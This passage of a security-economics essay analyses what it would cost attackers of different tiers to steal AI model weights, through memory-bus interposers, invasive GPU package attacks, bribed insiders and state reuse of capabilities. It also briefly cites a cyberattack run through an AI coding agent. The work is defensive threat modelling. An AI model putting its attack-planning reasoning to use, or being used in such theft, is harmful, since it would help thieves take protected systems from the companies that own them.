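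An OC4 operation has a 40–60 per cent chance of reaching the machine and a 20–40 per cent chance of defeating its hardware. The hardware score may already include the difficulty of reaching the machine, because the experts were supposed to consider whether the attacker could carry out any earlier steps that an attack requires. Multiplying the two scores, which gives 8–24 per cent, may therefore count that difficulty twice.

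An attack can also score low without needing expensive equipment. Nevo and colleagues mention researchers who used $3,000 worth of equipment to pick up electrical signals from outside a room and extract decryption keys. Yet attacks that exploit leaked signals score only 1 for OC3, which has a budget of $1 million. Skill, access and willingness must account for much of that low score.

The hardware score for OC3 may now be too low for bus attacks, because it dates from 2024 and academic groups broke the attestation of current servers with home-made interposers the following year. Those groups were smaller and had less money than a well-funded crime syndicate, so their results are strong evidence that an OC3 group could defeat the memory encryption. However, they worked on their own machines, which makes the results much weaker evidence that an OC3 group could do so inside somebody else's data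 centre.

### What each tier can afford

The table below compares these budgets with the costs of the two attacks and the difficulty of reaching the machine. "Affordable" means within the tier's resources, whether or not the attack is worthwhile. Site access has no market price, so the access column uses RAND's estimates of attackers' chances of getting past electronic locks, cameras and alarms.

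| Tier and budget | Bus attack | Invasive package attack | Access to a guarded site |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, $1,000 | Out of reach: the parts could use up the whole budget | Out of reach: one GPU costs $30,000 | Out of reach: up to 20% |
| OC2, $10,000 | Doubtful: enough for parts and perhaps a used server, but only weeks to work | Out of reach: one GPU costs $30,000 | Out of reach: up to 20% |
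| OC3, $1 million | Affordable: perhaps $600,000 with labour | Out of reach: about $8.6 million | Doubtful: up to 20%, but better with a bribe |
| OC4, $10 million | Affordable: perhaps $600,000 with labour | Doubtful: about $8.6 million | Doubtful: 40–60% |
| OC5, $1 billion | Affordable: perhaps $600,000 with labour | Affordable, if it is possible: $86 million at the high end | Affordable: over 80% |
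| How firm the figures are | Parts: firm. Labour: a guess | Weak: nobody has publicly demonstrated the attack | Weak: expert judgement, with wide disagreement |

An attacker normally needs access as well as one of the two techniques. An OC3 group can afford the bus attack, so the safety of the weights depends mostly on the guards. RAND puts insiders in the same tier because stopping them takes a similar level of investment. An insider usually has the access that an outside group lacks, but not the group's skills, so the two are most dangerous when they work together. The experts gave an OC3 group a 60–80 per cent chance of making progress through bribery, but that estimate applies only to a company with basic security.

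Guards do not stop two kinds of attacker. A cloud operator already has access to its own servers. And if the model owner releases the key to any genuine processor, an attacker can buy a server and carry out the bus attack at home.

The package attack is hardest to judge at OC4. Its estimated cost is just under the $10 million limit, but it assumes ten engineers working for two years, whereas an OC4 operation has 100 people for one year. RAND doesn't specify whether its budgets include salaries. If they do, $10 million pays for 100 people at $100,000 each and leaves nothing for equipment. If they don't, the attack only has to cover $2.6 million for GPUs and laboratory time, which is well within the budget, though having enough money doesn't make the attack technically possible.

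Security frameworks often exclude invasive attacks without considering who could pay for them. One example is the *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a draft by the American research organisation MITRE that accompanies its proposed attestation framework. The attackers it considers include a malicious insider at a cloud company who fully controls the host's software and may want to steal models. But MITRE assumes that none of them can physically reach the CPU chip, for example with a focused ion beam, and relies on the cloud company's physical security to prevent probing and glitching.

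Cost alone supports that assumption for OC1 to OC3, but not for OC5. MITRE also assumes that nobody has compromised the keys that sign attestations, but an OC3 group can afford the bus attack that compromises them. The draft treats the cloud company's software as hostile but trusts its guards. This is reasonable if the attacker is a rogue administrator, but not if the attacker is the company itself.

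### Using the same capability ten times

The table compares each budget with the full cost of developing and carrying out an attack. As RAND warns, this overstates the cost for states, because they reuse their tools.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state spends $50 million developing a way to read GPU packages and then $1 million each time it uses the method.

| Number of uses | Total cost | Average cost per use |
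|---|---|---|
| 1 | $51 million | $51 million |
| 10 | $60 million | $6 million |

If the method is used only once, it costs five times the OC4 budget. Over ten uses, the average cost per use falls well below that budget, because once the capability exists, another use costs only $1 million. An agency can therefore develop the method as a top priority and then use it in routine operations.

Reuse also changes which targets are worth attacking. Suppose each target is worth $20 million to the state and the attack works half the time, for an average gain of $10 million. On average, the state would lose $41 million if it had one target, start to profit at the sixth, and make a profit of $40 million with ten. If it had already developed the capability for another purpose, even a single target would bring an average profit of $9 million.

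A second copy of the same weights is worth nothing, so each of the ten uses has to target a different model or another valuable secret. Three companies that each replaced their main model every six months would produce ten new models in less than two years. The models would still have to run on GPUs that the state's method works on, and a new generation of hardware could force the state to repeat some of the development.

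Every use also risks exposing the method. If each use has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, and the state stops after exposure or after ten uses, it will get about 6.5 uses on average. The average cost per use then rises from $6 million to about $8.7 million, which is still a large saving.

Secret attack methods can stay useful for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND finding that, on average, 6.9 years pass between an exploit developer discovering a software flaw and someone else publicly disclosing it. A weakness in a GPU package could last even longer on existing hardware, because a software update can't add encryption circuits to a chip.

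### Who would find it worthwhile

An attacker may lack the money for an attack that would be profitable, or may have the money but better ways to spend it.

At OC1 and OC2, the second problem is more common. A hobbyist might build an interposer for the challenge or for publicity, as academics do, but stolen weights are worth little to most individuals. Low resale value isn't a complete protection, because someone who wanted only to embarrass the AI company could publish the weights without a buyer. That person's main obstacle would be getting the weights.

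An OC3 crime syndicate could afford a bus attack and might expect to profit from it, but it has better options. If the weights would sell for $20 million and the operation cost $1 million, the attack would break even at a 5 per cent chance of success, ignoring the penalty for getting caught. RAND's experts gave the same group a 60–80 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw and a more than 80 per cent chance of tricking an employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the market price of such flaws at $10,000 to $2.5 million, so the group could buy some of them instead of looking for its own.

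Those chances apply to a company with basic security, and frontier AI companies should do better. Confidential computing also makes some software attacks less useful, because control of the host no longer gives an attacker the weights. A syndicate would therefore choose a physical attack mainly when it had a willing insider and software attacks had failed.

A rival company could gain far more than a syndicate, perhaps billions of dollars, and could easily afford to hire an OC3 group. Legal risk deters such a company more than the price does. The $1 million limit is misleading in this case, because a client that expects to gain $1 billion can pay for a larger team.

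States have a similar choice at OC4. If weights are worth $300 million to a state, a $10 million operation breaks even with a 3.3 per cent chance of success. The state could afford to spend much more, so it would probably move the target into the top tier instead of giving up when the OC4 budget ran out. The OC4 limit is better understood as what a state spends on targets it considers routine than as a cap on what it would spend on frontier weights.

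Whether an OC5 attacker attempts a physical attack depends mostly on its priorities. Spending the full $1 billion for a 50 per cent chance of success makes sense only if the weights are worth more than $2 billion. At the same success rate, an $86 million package attack makes sense if they are worth more than $172 million, which is below most of the plausible range for a state. But even the most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations, and the specialists this one requires might otherwise work on a rival's military communications. A rational agency would bribe an engineer instead if that would get it the same model sooner.

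An OC5 operation can take years, while a model loses most of its commercial value in months. A state therefore has to develop an attack on a whole generation of GPUs in advance and use it on whichever models are running when the attack is ready. This favours states that expect to want frontier weights for years over those that want one specific model.

A state may not need any of this if the servers are on its own territory. During Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers entered data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. Soldiers can't decrypt memory, but they can hold a building for as long as engineers need to attack the hardware.

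### How much the estimates could be wrong

RAND's budgets are round numbers that differ by factors of ten or a hundred, and the attack costs are just as rough. A simple test is to make the attacks ten times cheaper or more expensive and see which tier could still pay:

| Cost assumption | Bus attack | Lowest tier that can pay | Package attack | Lowest tier that can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the estimate | $60,000 | OC3 | $860,000 | OC3 |
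| The estimate | $600,000 | OC3 | $8.6 million | OC4 |
| Ten times the estimate | $6 million | OC4 | $86 million | OC5 |

OC5 can afford both attacks in every row, while OC1 and OC2 can afford neither if they have to pay for the labour. The results for the middle tiers are less certain, and a model owner would be unwise to rely on the gap between an attack cost of $8.6 million and an attacker's budget of $10 million. But an owner can be fairly confident that cost alone won't stop a top-priority state operation.

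Experts who rely on the published record may also underestimate state attackers. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public. Outsiders can't easily check this, and people who work in security may have reasons to emphasise the threat, but it is consistent with how long the known state operations lasted.

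### Money, access and secrecy

A large budget doesn't guarantee access to a server room. An attacker can't quickly buy a long employment history, and an honest technician may refuse a larger bribe. Money is still useful when the attacker has time. Nevo and colleagues cite a Yahoo News report that the attackers behind Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the Natanz site.

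Criminals sometimes break into data centres with much less. Nevo and colleagues also describe a robbery at a Chicago data centre, the fourth break-in there in two years, in which attackers overpowered the guard and stole servers. But violent robbery is a poor way to steal weights from a confidential GPU, because unplugging the machine erases them from the HBM and the owner can revoke the server's access once the alarm goes off. The thief needs to remain unnoticed while the machine is running, or at least long enough to use a stolen key.

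A state can reduce the risk of recruiting an insider by hiding its identity. According to Nevo and colleagues, the recruiter can pretend to work for someone else and invent a cause that appeals to the employee, such as making AI research more open. If the employee reports the approach, the company learns that someone is interested but not necessarily who. In the break-even condition, the disguise reduces D, the damage from being caught, more than q, the chance of being caught.

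A larger budget can make secrecy harder, because more people may know about the operation. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that each of them has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of exposing it. Ten people would have a 98 per cent chance of keeping the secret for two years, 100 people a 90 per cent chance for one year, and 1,000 people only a 5 per cent chance for three years. Agencies reduce this risk by telling most staff only about their own part, so the real difference should be smaller. Even so, a state can't use 1,000 people on a covert operation as freely as its budget suggests.

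### What AI does to the price of expertise

RAND defines its attacker tiers partly by the number of skilled people. AI can now do some of their work, as it did in the 2025 cyberattack run through Claude Code, so a team of ten can attempt more than it could when RAND set the tiers in 2024. The 2026 reprint doesn't adjust for this.

The effect is probably larger for the bus attack, because much of its difficulty lies in reverse-engineering and programming, which AI could speed up. If AI cut the labour cost by 90 per cent, the estimate would fall from $600,000 to $60,000. That is still more than an OC2 attacker can spend, but a lone hacker who did the remaining work unpaid would need to pay only for the parts and a server. The OC2 row could then change from "doubtful" to "affordable", at least for someone practising on their own machine.

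A 90 per cent cut in engineering labour would reduce the total cost of the package attack from $8.6 million to about $3.2 million. That would be easier for an OC4 operation to afford but still too expensive for OC3. AI can help design the experiments and interpret the results, but the attacker still has to buy GPUs, rent machines and physically open packages, and will probably break many of them.

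AI may also help attackers find employees to approach and write more convincing messages to them. Someone still has to fit an interposer in a guarded building, so as technical work becomes cheaper, gaining access accounts for a larger share of an attack's cost.
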